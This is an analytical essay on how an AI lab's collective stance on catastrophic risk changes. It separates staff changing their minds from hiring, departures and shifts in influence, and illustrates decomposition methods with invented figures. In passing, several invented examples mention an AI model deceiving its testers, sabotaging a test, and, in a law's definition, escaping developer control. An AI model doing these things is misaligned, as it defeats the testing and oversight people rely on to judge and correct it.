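# Staff Turnover or Changed Minds: Explaining Shifts in an AI Lab's Views on Catastrophic Risk

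## What it means for a lab's view of risk to change

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. People at these companies argue, in public and among themselves, about whether the technology could cause a disaster on the scale of human extinction, and a lab's position on that question can change. In July 2026, for example, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Some of the signatories may have grown more worried. Others may have held the same view for ten years and only recently taken a job at a lab, or held it at the lab all along and kept quiet.

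California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to, and a large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law's text, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online collection of AI policy documents, sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" far below extinction. The term covers a single incident in which a model contributes materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. A lab can therefore publish a long document on catastrophic risk, as the law requires large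 frontier developers to do, without taking a position on extinction.

### Estimates of catastrophe

People in the field often state their view as a number called p(doom), short for the probability of doom. A plainer name is a catastrophe estimate: the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster, with the wording and time span stated. These details matter because published estimates differ in both. At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend. In September 2026 he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton's figure for extinction, in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, is 10% to 20%, with no time span. According to the same article, Dario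 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance in 2025 that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction.

A researcher can seem to have changed her mind about risk when she has only been asked about a different time span. Suppose she believes that the risk is the same every year and comes to 10% over ten years. Asked about twenty years, she should answer 19%, because the chance of getting through both decades is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. A journalist comparing the two answers would mistakenly report that her worry had nearly doubled.

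It is also unclear how firmly people hold these numbers. Axios observed that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. A move from 10% to 12% in one person's answer probably means very little, unlike a move from 10% to 40%.

### Belief, stance and expression

A company does not have a mind, so it is unclear what it means to say that a lab "is more worried than it was". Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a group to believe something, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* covers the main answers. On the summative view, a group believes something when all or nearly all of its members do. Margaret Gilbert objected that people commonly ascribe beliefs to groups without supposing that most members share them. On her account, members need only jointly commit to believing something "as a body", after which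 anyone who departs from that view can expect a rebuke from the rest. Wray replied that this describes what a group accepts, which differs from what it believes. Lackey later proposed an intermediate view, on which a significant share of the group's operative members must believe the claim and their reasons must be coherent when put together.

This debate is useful for understanding a lab because each side identifies something real. The staff have an average view of the risk. The leaders have their own views, which may put the risk much higher or lower than the staff average. The lab also has a risk stance, meaning the position on catastrophic risk that it takes through its statements, policies and decisions. A press officer can be fully committed to the stance, in Gilbert's sense, while privately rejecting it.

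Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is a convenient case because people at every level spoke about risk within a few weeks. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger backed him. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (ways of supervising very capable systems), added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If Marks is right, leaders are on average more concerned than staff as a whole, though he gave no figures and may have been generalising from the people he knows. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes the company spokesperson's reply, which referred to "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks".

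Then in October Anthropic published its prospectus for investors. In it, the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that the concern exists "within our organization", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). She also cited Amodei's own figure of 10% to 25%, which the company did not adopt in the warning she quoted. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), thought the prospectus downplayed the danger "quite a lot".

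What people say can also differ from what they believe. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear in private. His account calls for some caution because he was leaving in protest, but Hubinger, who was staying, wrote that Coxon was correct. Axios noted that critics suspect the labs of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and to invite rules that favour the companies already in the lead. So an outsider cannot assume that public statements either understate or overstate private worry. SB 53 narrows the gap between statement and belief a little. It forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except for reasonable statements made in good faith, but it does not require employees to disclose what they think.

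In a simple model, a lab's stance is a weighted average of its members' beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this linear pooling, and the weights can be equal or can favour recognised experts. In a lab, a person's influence weight is how much her view counts towards the stance, and a chief executive's weight may exceed that of several hundred engineers combined.

Real decisions do not always behave like averages, though. Suppose three executives agree to delay a model if, and only if, it is dangerous and its safeguards are weak. The first thinks both conditions hold, the second thinks the model is dangerous but the safeguards are strong, and the third thinks the safeguards are weak but the model is harmless. If they vote on the delay itself, it loses two to one. If they vote separately on each condition, both pass two to one, so the model is delayed. Kornhauser and Sager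 described this pattern, known as the "doctrinal paradox", for panels of judges in 1986. A lab that changed its voting procedure could therefore reverse its decision even if the same people held the same opinions.

### Five routes to a changed stance

Suppose a lab described extinction as a remote worry two years ago and now describes it as a serious one. Stayers are people who worked there at both dates, joiners only at the later date, and leavers only at the earlier one. Five things could explain the change, alone or together. The examples are invented.

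1. Stayers update: an engineer who put catastrophe at 3% watches a model deceive its testers and now says 12%.
2. Joiners differ from the people already there: the lab hires sixty safety researchers who have said 20% since they were students.
3. Leavers differ from the people who remain: thirty engineers who find the whole subject silly quit to start a games company.
4. Influence shifts among stayers: the chief executive takes the final say over releases from the head of product and gives it to the head of safety, and both still think what they thought before.
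5. People say something different while believing the same: a chief scientist who has told friends 15% for years repeats the figure to a Senate committee.

Within-person change occurs when people who stay at the lab update their views. Composition change is a shift in the group's average view caused by people joining or leaving. Reweighting occurs when influence moves between people who stay. A single event can involve more than one of these. For example, a new chief executive hired from outside is a joiner whose views carry enormous weight.

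The routes can also have opposite effects. For example, if Coxon was more worried than his average colleague, his resignation slightly lowered the average worry among Anthropic's staff, while his post about the danger went on to draw more than 110 million views. Similarly, a lab's stance may stay the same for three years because longtime staff have grown frightened while calm new hires have kept the average where it was.

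### Asking the same people twice

To find out whether the staff who stayed have changed their minds, we need to know what the same people thought at both dates. Most opinion surveys do not provide this. A repeated cross-section puts the same questions to a fresh sample each time, as the British Social Attitudes Survey has done in most years since 1983. A panel goes back to the same people, as the British study Understanding Society has done every year since 2009 with about 50,000 individuals. The UK Data Service's *Analysing change over time* explains that fresh samples can show whether smoking has become less common among men, but not whether any particular man has quit smoking.

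The same limit applies to a lab. Suppose a lab has 100 employees who all put the risk of catastrophe at 5%. Over the next two years, all 100 might stay and raise their estimates to 10%. Alternatively, they might all stay and keep their estimates at 5% while the lab hires 100 more people who say 15%. In both cases, surveys that draw a new sample each time would show the average rising from 5% to 10%. Sociologists separate net change from gross change for this reason. The encyclopedia article *Longitudinal Research* gives the example of two censuses, ten years apart, that show a growing share of people in service jobs. The totals don't show how many people moved into those jobs, how many moved out, or how much the working population changed in between.

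Following individuals also guards against mistaking an old difference for a new one. Lipps (2021), in *Panel Surveys*, gives a made-up example. People with jobs rate their wellbeing at 8 out of 10 and people who have just lost theirs rate it at 6, so a single survey suggests that unemployment lowers wellbeing by 2 points. A panel would show that the second group had fallen from 8 to 6, but that people who kept their jobs had also fallen, from 9 to 8, over the same period. The effect of unemployment is therefore 1 point, and the other point of the gap existed before anyone lost a job. Similarly, a gap in worry between lab employees and other programmers might have existed before the employees joined the lab.

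Panels also have drawbacks. People drop out, and according to Lipps those whose circumstances have changed do so more often, which is a problem for a study of change. Repeated questioning can also alter the answers (panel conditioning). An engineer who has never thought about extinction may start to do so because a survey asked her to estimate its probability. Fresh samples are better when the aim is only to track the average of a changing population, as *Why Panel Surveys?* (Pforr and Schröder 2016) argues, since an ageing panel may no longer resemble the population it came from.

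Pforr and Schröder consider it impossible to measure past attitudes by asking people to recall them, although this would be much cheaper. People use their present circumstances as an anchor when they recall the past, and the resulting error is very large for subjective matters. A researcher who says today that she was already worried in 2022 may be right, but her memory is poor evidence for it.

### Why the distinction matters

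Suppose five hundred researchers at a lab, working with models the public has not seen, all raise their estimates of catastrophic risk in the same spring. An outsider who cannot inspect their evidence can still learn something about the risk, because the researchers who saw it became more worried. But if the lab's average estimate rose because it hired people who were already worried, the outsider learns that recruiters' preferences changed or that worried people became more interested in working there, and the risk itself may not have changed.

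The five hundred tell us more if they made up their minds separately. Condorcet proved in 1785 that if the members of a group judge independently, and each is right more often than not, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. With members who are each right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. This result depends on independence, which real groups often lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an information cascade, which Bikhchandani and colleagues first identified in 1992. Nearly everyone in a group has private information that Nissan shares are a better buy than General Motors, but the first person to act has the opposite information and buys General Motors. The second sees the purchase, doubts her own information and follows. The third sees two purchases, and soon people are buying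 a share that most of them would have rejected on their own.

Colleagues at a lab eat lunch together, read the same posts and know what the senior people think, so their risk estimates may not be independent. If 500 of them raise their estimates, they may all be responding to one alarming experiment that one person ran and the rest heard about, or they may be following a fashion with no experiment behind it. A panel survey would record within-person change in either case.

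Hiring can make a lab's view of a risk more accurate by bringing in people who know more about it. For example, a lab that recruits biologists with experience of dangerous pathogens may become more worried about engineered pandemics. Departures can be informative too, since people sometimes resign over what they have seen. Staff turnover is usually weaker evidence about the risk itself than staff changing their minds, but I don't expect this to hold in every case.

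The changes probably also differ in how easily they reverse. A researcher who changed her mind because of a test result is likely to keep her new view until someone explains the result away, and she takes it with her if she moves to a rival lab. An average level of concern that rose through hiring can fall again within a year if the lab doubles in size and recruits from ordinary software companies. A lab can reverse a change in its public tone in an afternoon, and beliefs that followed a fashion may also reverse quickly.

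How to alter a lab's stance on risk depends on what determines that stance. Evidence and argument may persuade people who stay at the lab, but they will do little where the stance depends on who applies for jobs and who leaves. In that case, changes to recruitment, interviews, pay and working conditions would do more. If a single executive has most of the influence, a new rule about who approves releases may matter more than persuading a thousand engineers. If people already hold a view but fear the consequences of stating it, further persuasion won't help, and legal protection for employees who speak up might do more.

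## How to divide a change in the average among stayers, joiners and leavers

In this invented example, a lab asks all its employees, on two dates two years apart, for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Everyone answers, and the lab records each person's answer. On the first date it has 200 staff, whose answers average 15%. On the second it has 500, and the average is 8.4%. Yet among the 150 people who worked there on both dates, the average rose from 12% to 14%. A journalist who saw only the overall averages would miss this rise and report that staff had become much less worried. The 50 people who left had averaged 24%, and the 350 who joined average 6%.

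A little algebra divides the fall of 6.6 percentage points among these groups. On the first date, stayers make up 75% of the staff and future leavers 25%, so the average is 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 24 = 15. Because the two shares sum to one, we can rewrite this as the stayers' average plus a correction for the leavers:

15 = 12 + 0.25 × (24 − 12)

On the second date joiners make up 70% of the staff, and the same step gives the stayers' average plus a correction for the joiners:

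8.4 = 14 + 0.7 × (6 − 14)

Subtracting the earlier line from the later one gives the general formula:

change = (stayers after − stayers before) + joiner share × (joiners − stayers after) + leaver share × (stayers before − leavers)

For this lab, the stayer term is 14 − 12 = +2.0, the joiner term is 0.7 × (6 − 14) = −5.6, and the leaver term is 0.25 × (12 − 24) = −3.0, which sum to −6.6. The joiner share (0.7) is a fraction of the later staff, and the leaver share (0.25) is a fraction of the original staff. The leaver term subtracts the leavers' average from the stayers' so that it is negative when the more worried people leave, since their departure lowers the overall average.

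Within-person change is therefore +2.0 points and composition change is −8.6. If the 350 recruits had averaged 14%, like the stayers they joined, the joiner term would have been zero no matter how many people had been recruited.

The +2.0 is a net figure, so 75 stayers might have gone up by 10 points while the other 75 came down by 6. The formula holds for any numbers, so it doesn't show whether the stayers would have changed their views in the same way if nobody had joined or left.

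### Choosing what to compare people with

Economists developed this kind of formula to study productivity. An industry can become more productive because its firms improve or because better firms replace worse ones. Surviving, entering and exiting firms correspond to stayers, joiners and leavers. The formula above follows *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit* (Melitz and Polanec, 2015), which weights each firm by its market share. *Superstars or Super-Villains?* (2025) sets out the same formula for a study of firms in Indonesia.

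An older method, from *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, 2001), has five terms and compares everyone with the overall average on the first date, 15% for the lab. Two of the terms include the change in the stayers' share of the staff, which falls from 75% to 30% (−0.45).

| Term | Calculation for the lab | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Within | stayers' old share × their change: 0.75 × 2 | +1.50 |
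| Between | change in stayers' share × (stayers before − 15): −0.45 × −3 | +1.35 |
| Cross | change in stayers' share × their change: −0.45 × 2 | −0.90 |
| Entry | joiner share × (joiners − 15): 0.7 × −9 | −6.30 |
| Exit | −1 × leaver share × (leavers − 15): −0.25 × 9 | −2.25 |

The total is again −6.6. The between term is positive even though no stayer's share grew relative to another's. Each stayer's share of the average fell from 1/200 to 1/500 as the lab grew. Because the stayers' estimates had been lower than the 15% average, the method counts this fall in their share as raising the average. It attributes the effect to the stayers, although hiring caused it.

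Subtracting the same reference level from everyone's answer on both dates lowers both averages by the same amount, so the change between them stays the same. The choice of reference level does affect each group's term, because each group's share of the staff differs between the dates. In this lab, raising the reference level by one point lowers the joiner term by 0.70, raises the leaver term by 0.25 and raises the combined stayer term by 0.45, so the total is unchanged.

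Melitz and Polanec compare their method with two others that also use a single reference level for everyone. Baily, Hulten and Campbell, in 1992, in effect used zero. Griliches and Regev, in 1995, used the midpoint between the two overall averages, here 11.7%. Applied to the lab, the four choices give these results:

| Reference level | Stayers | Joiners | Leavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −4.80 | +4.20 | −6.00 |
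| Midpoint of the two averages (11.7%) | +0.47 | −3.99 | −3.08 |
| Average on the first date (15%) | +1.95 | −6.30 | −2.25 |
| Stayers on the same date (14% for joiners, 12% for leavers) | +2.00 | −5.60 | −3.00 |

With a reference level of zero, hiring 350 unusually calm people appears to add 4.2 points of worry. The entry term in that method is positive no matter who joins, so it is of no use here.

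The case against the two middle rows is subtler. Melitz and Polanec imagine an economy of identical firms that all improve at the same rate, then replace some of them with other identical firms. Growth is the same as it would have been without the replacement, so they think entry and exit should contribute nothing. In a lab, the equivalent would be that everyone is at 10% on the first date and 14% on the second, and half the staff have been replaced by people who think as their colleagues do. Comparing people with stayers on the same date attributes all 4 points to the stayers. Using the first-date average as the reference attributes 2 of the 4 points to the joiners. The midpoint method attributes 2 to the stayers, 1 to the joiners and 1 to the leavers.

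Melitz and Polanec call this a bias, and in their data it was large. Labour productivity in Slovenian manufacturing rose by about 50 log points (hundredths of a natural logarithm, close to percentages for small changes) between 1995 and 2000. New firms contributed +9.9 points when compared with the 1995 average, +4.1 when compared with the midpoint of the 1995 and 2000 averages, and −2.3 when compared with surviving firms in 2000. The sign changes because the new firms were more productive than the average firm in 1995 but less productive than the survivors in 2000.

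"Bias" may be too strong a word, because the joiners at 14% replaced people who had been at 10%, and someone who wants to know how today's staff differ from the old staff could reasonably count that difference. But to find out whether people changed their minds, it makes more sense to compare joiners with the staff already there, so that the joiner term excludes a general rise in worry.

The division also depends on the length of the interval. In the American manufacturing studies that Foster and colleagues reviewed, plants that closed before the second date held 2% of employment at the first date when the dates were a year apart, and 28% when they were a decade apart. A lab that doubles in size every year would show the same effect much sooner. Suppose a researcher joins in 2025 with a risk estimate of 5% and raises it to 15% in 2026. In a comparison of 2024 with 2026, she is a joiner at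 15%. In two yearly comparisons, she is a joiner at 5% and then a stayer whose estimate rose by 10 points. Someone who joins and leaves between the two dates does not appear at all.

### Kitagawa, Firebaugh and Price

The idea is much older than its use in productivity research. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way of dividing the difference between two populations' death rates into a composition part and a rate part. One population may have the higher death rate because its members are older, or because people die more often at each age. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) gives her formula. The composition part is the difference in each category's share of the population, multiplied by the average of the category's two rates. The rate part is the difference in each category's rate, multiplied by the average of its two shares.

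Suppose we sort the same lab by job. It has 100 researchers averaging 20% and 100 engineers averaging 10% on the first date, and 100 researchers averaging 18% and 400 engineers averaging 6% on the second. The researchers' share has dropped from 50% to 20%, so the composition part is −0.3 × 19 + 0.3 × 8 = −3.3. The rate part is 0.35 × −2 + 0.65 × −4 = −3.3. Kitagawa also had a three-part version, which separates out the interaction, the effect of composition and rates changing together. Measured from the first date, the parts are −3.0 for composition, −3.0 for rates and −0.6 for the interaction. The two-part version splits that −0.6 equally between composition and rates.

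Stayers in both jobs became more worried, even though the average for each job fell. The 50 researchers who stayed rose from 16% to 18%, but 50 colleagues at 24% left and 50 new ones joined at 18%. The 100 original engineers all stayed and rose from 10% to 12%, but 300 new ones joined at 4%. An analyst with only the headcount and average for each job would wrongly conclude that half of the overall fall came from the changing mix of jobs and half from people in each job becoming less worried. Kitagawa's arithmetic is sound, but it isolates within-person change only if the categories separate stayers from joiners and leavers.

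Her method has the practical advantage of needing only each category's share and average, not individual records, so a lab could release enough data for the calculation without revealing what any employee said. Oaxaca and Sierminska make this point about confidential data in general.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* extends the approach to any number of factors and warns against confusing decomposition with regression. Race may strongly predict whether a person is poor, even if changes in the population's racial makeup account for very little of a change in poverty. Similarly, working on safety might predict an employee's catastrophe estimate better than anything else about her, but if safety staff are 15% of the lab on both dates, the mix of safety and other staff accounts for none of the change.

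A repeated cross-section draws a new sample each time, so its respondents can't be sorted into stayers and joiners. Firebaugh (1992), in *Where does social change come from?*, criticised the assumption that "public opinion changes because opinions change", which overlooks changes in who makes up the public. He showed how to separate the two sources of change by using birth year. Because a person's birth year never changes, surveys in 1972 and 1988 can sample the same generation without reaching the same individuals. In American data on gender roles from those years, turnover contributed steadily to the move away from traditional attitudes, while the contribution of individual change was erratic from survey to survey.

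In the linear version of Firebaugh's method, the researcher fits a regression that predicts the attitude from birth year and survey year. The survey-year coefficient, multiplied by the number of years covered, estimates change within generations. The birth-year coefficient, multiplied by the rise in the average birth year, estimates the effect of younger generations replacing older ones. *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) applied the method to 39,772 American survey responses. The share of respondents who saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. Change within generations accounted for 27.2 points and replacement for 17.4. These sum to 44.6, less than the actual rise of 46.5, because a regression only approximates the data. From 1973 to 1991 opinion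 barely changed, because an estimated fall of 4.6 points within generations offset an estimated rise of 4.8 points from replacement.

A lab could apply the same method to the year people joined, treating everyone hired in 2023 as a cohort and using fresh samples to track its average. But a lab cohort can lose half its members in a few years, far faster than a generation of adults does. If the worried members leave first, the cohort's average falls even though nobody has changed their mind, and the method would count this as change within the cohort.

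Biologists have an equation with the same structure. George Price published it in the early 1970s to describe how the average of a trait, such as antler size, changes from one generation to the next. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it as

change in average = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

where z is a parent's trait, w is the parent's contribution to the next generation relative to the average parent's, and Δz is the difference between the parent and its offspring. The covariance measures selection: if parents with large antlers have more offspring, the average rises. The other term, transmission, covers offspring differing from their parents.

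To apply this to a lab, treat each stayer as her own offspring and each leaver as a parent with none. Selection takes the average of the original staff from 15% to the stayers' 12%, a change of −3, and transmission adds 2 as the stayers update. These are exactly the leaver and stayer terms in Melitz and Polanec's formula. The original equation has no place for joiners, since every offspring needs a parent. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith extended it to cover newcomers, and Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives a simpler form in which a fraction p of the later population has no ancestors:

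change = (1 − p) × (selection + transmission) + p × (newcomers − original average)

For the lab, p is 0.7 and the result is 0.3 × (−3 + 2) + 0.7 × (6 − 15) = −0.3 − 6.3 = −6.6. The stayers' 2 points contribute only 0.6 to this total, because stayers are 30% of the later staff.

Van Veelen and colleagues compared the Price equation to a footballer's remark that you win by scoring more goals than the opponent, which is true but useless. Gardner answers that the equation defines the parts of a change, so that people who argue about selection mean the same thing by the word. It was never meant to predict what a population will do. The formulas for the lab likewise define the parts of a change in its average view but don't predict the change.

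### Putting the events in order

The methods so far put the stayers' contribution at +2.0, +1.95, +1.5, +0.6 or +0.47. Much of this disagreement disappears if we imagine the lab changing in stages. Suppose the leavers go first, which takes the average from 15% to 12%. The stayers then update, which raises it to 14%, and the joiners arrive and lower it to 8.4%. The steps are −3.0, +2.0 and −5.6, the same as in Melitz and Polanec's formula. There are five other orders, and each gives a different division. The table assumes that leavers stay at 24% until they leave.

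| Order of events | Stayers update | Joiners arrive | Leavers go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave, update, join | +2.0 | −5.6 | −3.0 |
| Leave, join, update | +0.6 | −4.2 | −3.0 |
| Update, leave, join | +1.5 | −5.6 | −2.5 |
| Update, join, leave | +1.5 | −6.7 | −1.4 |
| Join, leave, update | +0.6 | −5.7 | −1.5 |
| Join, update, leave | +0.5 | −5.7 | −1.4 |
| Average of all six | +1.1 | −5.6 | −2.1 |

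In every row, the 150 stayers raise their estimates by 2 points, a total of 300 points. How much this raises the average depends on how many people are on staff at the time. The increase is 2.0 points with 150 people, 1.5 with 200, 0.6 with 500 and about 0.5 with 550.

People at a real lab join, leave and change their minds in the same week, so none of these orders is the true one. One response is to average over all of them, as in the bottom row. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, explain the procedure, which Shorrocks (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, based on the Shapley value from game theory. The Shapley value divides a team's winnings among the players by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could have joined the team. According to Audoly and colleagues,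 this is the only method with four properties: the parts sum to the total, the order of the factors makes no difference, a factor that never affects the outcome gets zero, and rescaling or adding outcomes rescales or adds the parts in the same way. The number of combinations to calculate doubles with each added factor, from 8 for three factors to 1,024 for ten, although grouping related factors reduces it.

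Averaging is a fair way to settle an arbitrary choice, but the +1.1 it gives for stayers does not measure anything that happened. The people who stayed became 2 points more worried, which made the enlarged lab's average 0.6 points higher than if the same staff had not changed their views. Both figures are easy to explain to someone who has never heard of the Shapley value, and for a lab I would rather see them than the +1.1.

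### Influence weights

So far we have counted each employee equally, which is right for measuring what the staff think. To measure the lab's risk stance, we instead multiply each person's estimate by their influence weight, where the weights sum to one, and add up the results.

Suppose ten executives hold half of the weight in a lab's stance, or 5% each. Nine put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and the tenth puts it at 40%. The tenth leaves, and a successor with the same weight puts it at 5%. If nothing else changes, the stance moves by 0.05 × (5 − 40) = −1.75 points. In a survey that weighted all 500 of the lab's staff equally, the same replacement would move the average by only 0.07 points.

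Influence can also move between people who stay. To measure this, Melitz and Polanec use Olley and Pakes's 1996 result that a weighted average equals the plain average plus a term for how far the weights favour people with high estimates. That term, which economists call a covariance, is the sum, over everyone in the group, of (weight − average weight) × (estimate − average estimate).

If four leaders with estimates of 4%, 6%, 10% and 20% each have a quarter of the influence, their weighted average equals the plain average, 10%, and the covariance is zero. If the chief executive then reorganises the company and their weights become 10%, 20%, 20% and 50%, the weighted average rises to 13.6%. Nobody has changed her mind, so the whole rise of 3.6 points comes from reweighting. If each leader's estimate had also risen by 1 point, the weighted average would have been 14.6%, with 1 point of the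 rise due to within-person change and 3.6 to reweighting. The full formula for a stance therefore has four terms: the change in the stayers' plain average, the change in their covariance, the joiner term and the leaver term, with shares of influence in place of shares of headcount.

This calculation weights each stayer by their share of the stayers' total influence, which avoids the dilution that produced the +1.35 in Foster and colleagues' between term. It also shows what happens to a leaver's influence. Suppose a chief executive who puts the risk at 30% holds 40% of the weight, and two deputies at 10% and 20% hold 30% each, so the lab's stance is 21%. She leaves, and the deputy at 10% takes 80% of the weight. The stance falls to 12%. Losing her accounts for 0.4 × (15 − 30) = −6 points, which would have been the whole change if the deputies had divided her influence equally. The remaining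 −3 points come from the reweighting between the deputies.

No instrument measures influence, and the choice of weights can reverse the result. In the lab that grew from 200 to 500, suppose that ten of the stayers are executives who hold half of the weight on both dates, and that their average rises from 12% to 26%. The earlier figures all still hold if the other stayers' average rises by only about 1 point. The average across all staff still falls from 15% to 8.4%, but the weighted stance rises from 13.6% to 17.0%.

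The most defensible weights probably come from formal powers, such as who votes on a release, who can veto it and who signs the safety policy. Even these fit a weighted average imperfectly, because a safety chief with a veto has a lot of influence over a model she wants to stop and perhaps very little over one she is willing to approve. Influence also depends on the subject. The head of biosecurity may decide what the lab says about pathogens but have no say in what it publishes about extinction.

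An analyst could instead estimate the weights from past decisions, by checking whose stated views best predicted them. Labs make few such decisions, and the method easily becomes circular. If a lab turns cautious soon after a worried executive arrives, some weight for her will always fit the facts, and she will then appear to explain the change. It is safer to fix several sets of weights before looking at the estimates, including equal ones, and to trust a conclusion more if it holds under all of them. Foster and colleagues note that averaging each share over the two dates, as Griliches and Regev did, reduces the effect of random errors in the weights. However, the within term then includes some of the effect of shifting shares.

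### Means, medians and log-odds

Even with perfect records and agreed weights, the direction of the change can depend on whether the estimates are summarised by their mean or their median. Suppose ten people stay at a small lab. Nine go from 1% to 2%, and one goes from 40% to 25%. The mean falls from 4.9% to 4.3%, while the median rises from 1% to 2%. It is unclear whether the group has become more worried, even though nobody joined or left and the weights stayed the same.

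The mean gives the 15-point drop more weight than the nine one-point rises combined. The median doesn't depend on how far the extremes lie from the middle. For those ten executives, it is 10% both before and after the one at 40% is replaced by one at 5%.

The formula for stayers, joiners and leavers works for means because a group's mean is the weighted average of the means of its parts. Medians lack this property, but averaging over orders still works for them because it applies to any quantity we can recalculate at each stage. If everyone in the 200-to-500 lab gives exactly the average answer for their group, the median falls from 12% to 6%. Averaging over the six orders then gives +1 point for the stayers, −7 for the joiners and 0 for the leavers, whereas leavers accounted for 3 points of the fall in the mean.

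Another option is log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. On this scale the step from 1% to 2% is about 17 times as large as the step from 40% to 41%. This is a good way to measure changes of mind because, by Bayes' rule, evidence that is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not should double a person's odds. Such evidence takes someone at 1% to about 2% and someone at 40% to about 57%, which is the same change in log-odds. The average log-odds of the ten people at the small lab rose by 0.56, so by this measure they became more worried.

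Switching to log-odds changes the division for the larger lab too. If everyone again gives their group's average answer, joiners account for 95% of the fall and leavers for 31%, while stayers offset 26%. When the fall was measured in percentage points, these figures were 85%, 45% and 30%.

The same problem arises with real data. When Melitz and Polanec switched from the logarithm of productivity to productivity itself, the share of the surviving firms' growth that came from reallocation between them rose from 27% to 36%. In the ordinary linear model in Kranjac and Wagmiller's study, change within generations accounted for 58% of the shift in attitudes and replacement for 37%. In a logistic model, which works in log-odds, the shares were 62% and 45%, which add up to 107%.

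Log-odds are a serious problem in surveys about extinction because some people answer 0%. The log-odds of zero are minus infinity, so a single such answer makes the average meaningless unless the analyst replaces it with a small number, and the result can depend heavily on the number she picks. The mean of the probabilities is the natural choice for a question about expected harm, because a person at 40% expects forty times as much harm as a person at 1%. Log-odds are better for a question about how far evidence has moved people, provided that few of the answers are zero.

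## Why the division does not by itself show the cause

In the lab that grew from 200 to 500 people, stayers raised the average estimate by 2.0 points, while joiners lowered it by 5.6 and leavers by 3.0. Different histories would produce the same three numbers. New evidence may have made the stayers more worried, while recruitment and resignations outweighed the effect on the average. The stayers may instead have become worried because the colleagues who left influenced them. Or the chief executive may have decided that the lab should be calmer and recruited calmer people.

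### People who change their minds and then quit

Suppose a lab surveys its 100 employees in January, and they all put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. In March, ten of them watch a model sabotage a test, raise their estimates to 40%, and resign. Nobody else changes their mind and nobody joins, so a December survey finds the remaining 90 people still at 10%. The stayer term is zero. The leaver term is also zero, because each leaver's last recorded answer is 10%, the same as everyone else's. The division therefore shows no updating, even though a tenth of the lab raised their estimates by 30 points before resigning.

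If the lab had surveyed the ten as they left, it would have found that the average rose from 10% to 13% when they updated and fell back to 10% when they left. This error probably matters more for catastrophic risk than for most subjects, because a sudden rise in worry is a reason to resign. A similar error occurs when joiners update before their first survey. The lab could prevent this by surveying them on their first day.

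Exit surveys can be unreliable because someone who has resigned may exaggerate her worry to justify the decision, or play it down to protect her references. People also change in the months before they leave. According to a London School of Economics blog post, many studies have found that people with few work contacts are more likely to quit, but people who expect to leave may drop their contacts first. Similarly, an engineer who has accepted a better-paid job may start to think worse of her old employer.

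Frequent surveys can show whether her worry rose before or after she began to think about leaving. They also catch changes that would reverse between less frequent surveys. In *Dynamic Networks and Behavior*, Steglich, Snijders and Pearson followed friendships, smoking and drinking at a Scottish secondary school through three surveys between 1995 and 1997. They estimated that, on top of the changes they observed, another 7% to 10% had been reversed before the next survey.

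### Turnover that changes the minds of those who stay

Suppose the lab of 100 people at 10% hires 20 safety researchers at 30%. Over the next year the newcomers persuade their colleagues, who move to 14%, and the lab's average rises to 16.7%. Under the formula, 4.0 points of the rise come from stayers and 2.7 from joiners. But all 6.7 points are an effect of recruitment, because the average would not have changed without the hiring.

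Departures can change minds too. When a respected researcher resigns over safety, her colleagues may infer that she saw something they missed. Or they may become less worried because, with her gone, they hear fewer arguments for worry. Both effects would appear in the accounts as within-person change, even though a departure caused them. *Network Perceptions and Turnover in Three Organizations* (2010), a study of how fast-food workers react when people they consider friends leave, cites a case study by Burt and Ronchi in which turnover at an organisation in crisis badly damaged the attitudes of those who stayed.

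One departure can also cause others. The World Economic Forum's *A study of one million employees shows what happens when colleagues leave* (2023) describes research on about a million employee records from a large retailer for 2014 and 2015, in which departures by top performers led to further departures. Advisory Board's *When an employee leaves, will others follow?* (2023) reports that layoffs affected employees in the top 40% for performance more than weaker performers. Shop staff may not behave like AI researchers, but one person's change of mind at a lab could similarly lead five people who had not changed theirs to resign, which would increase the leaver term.

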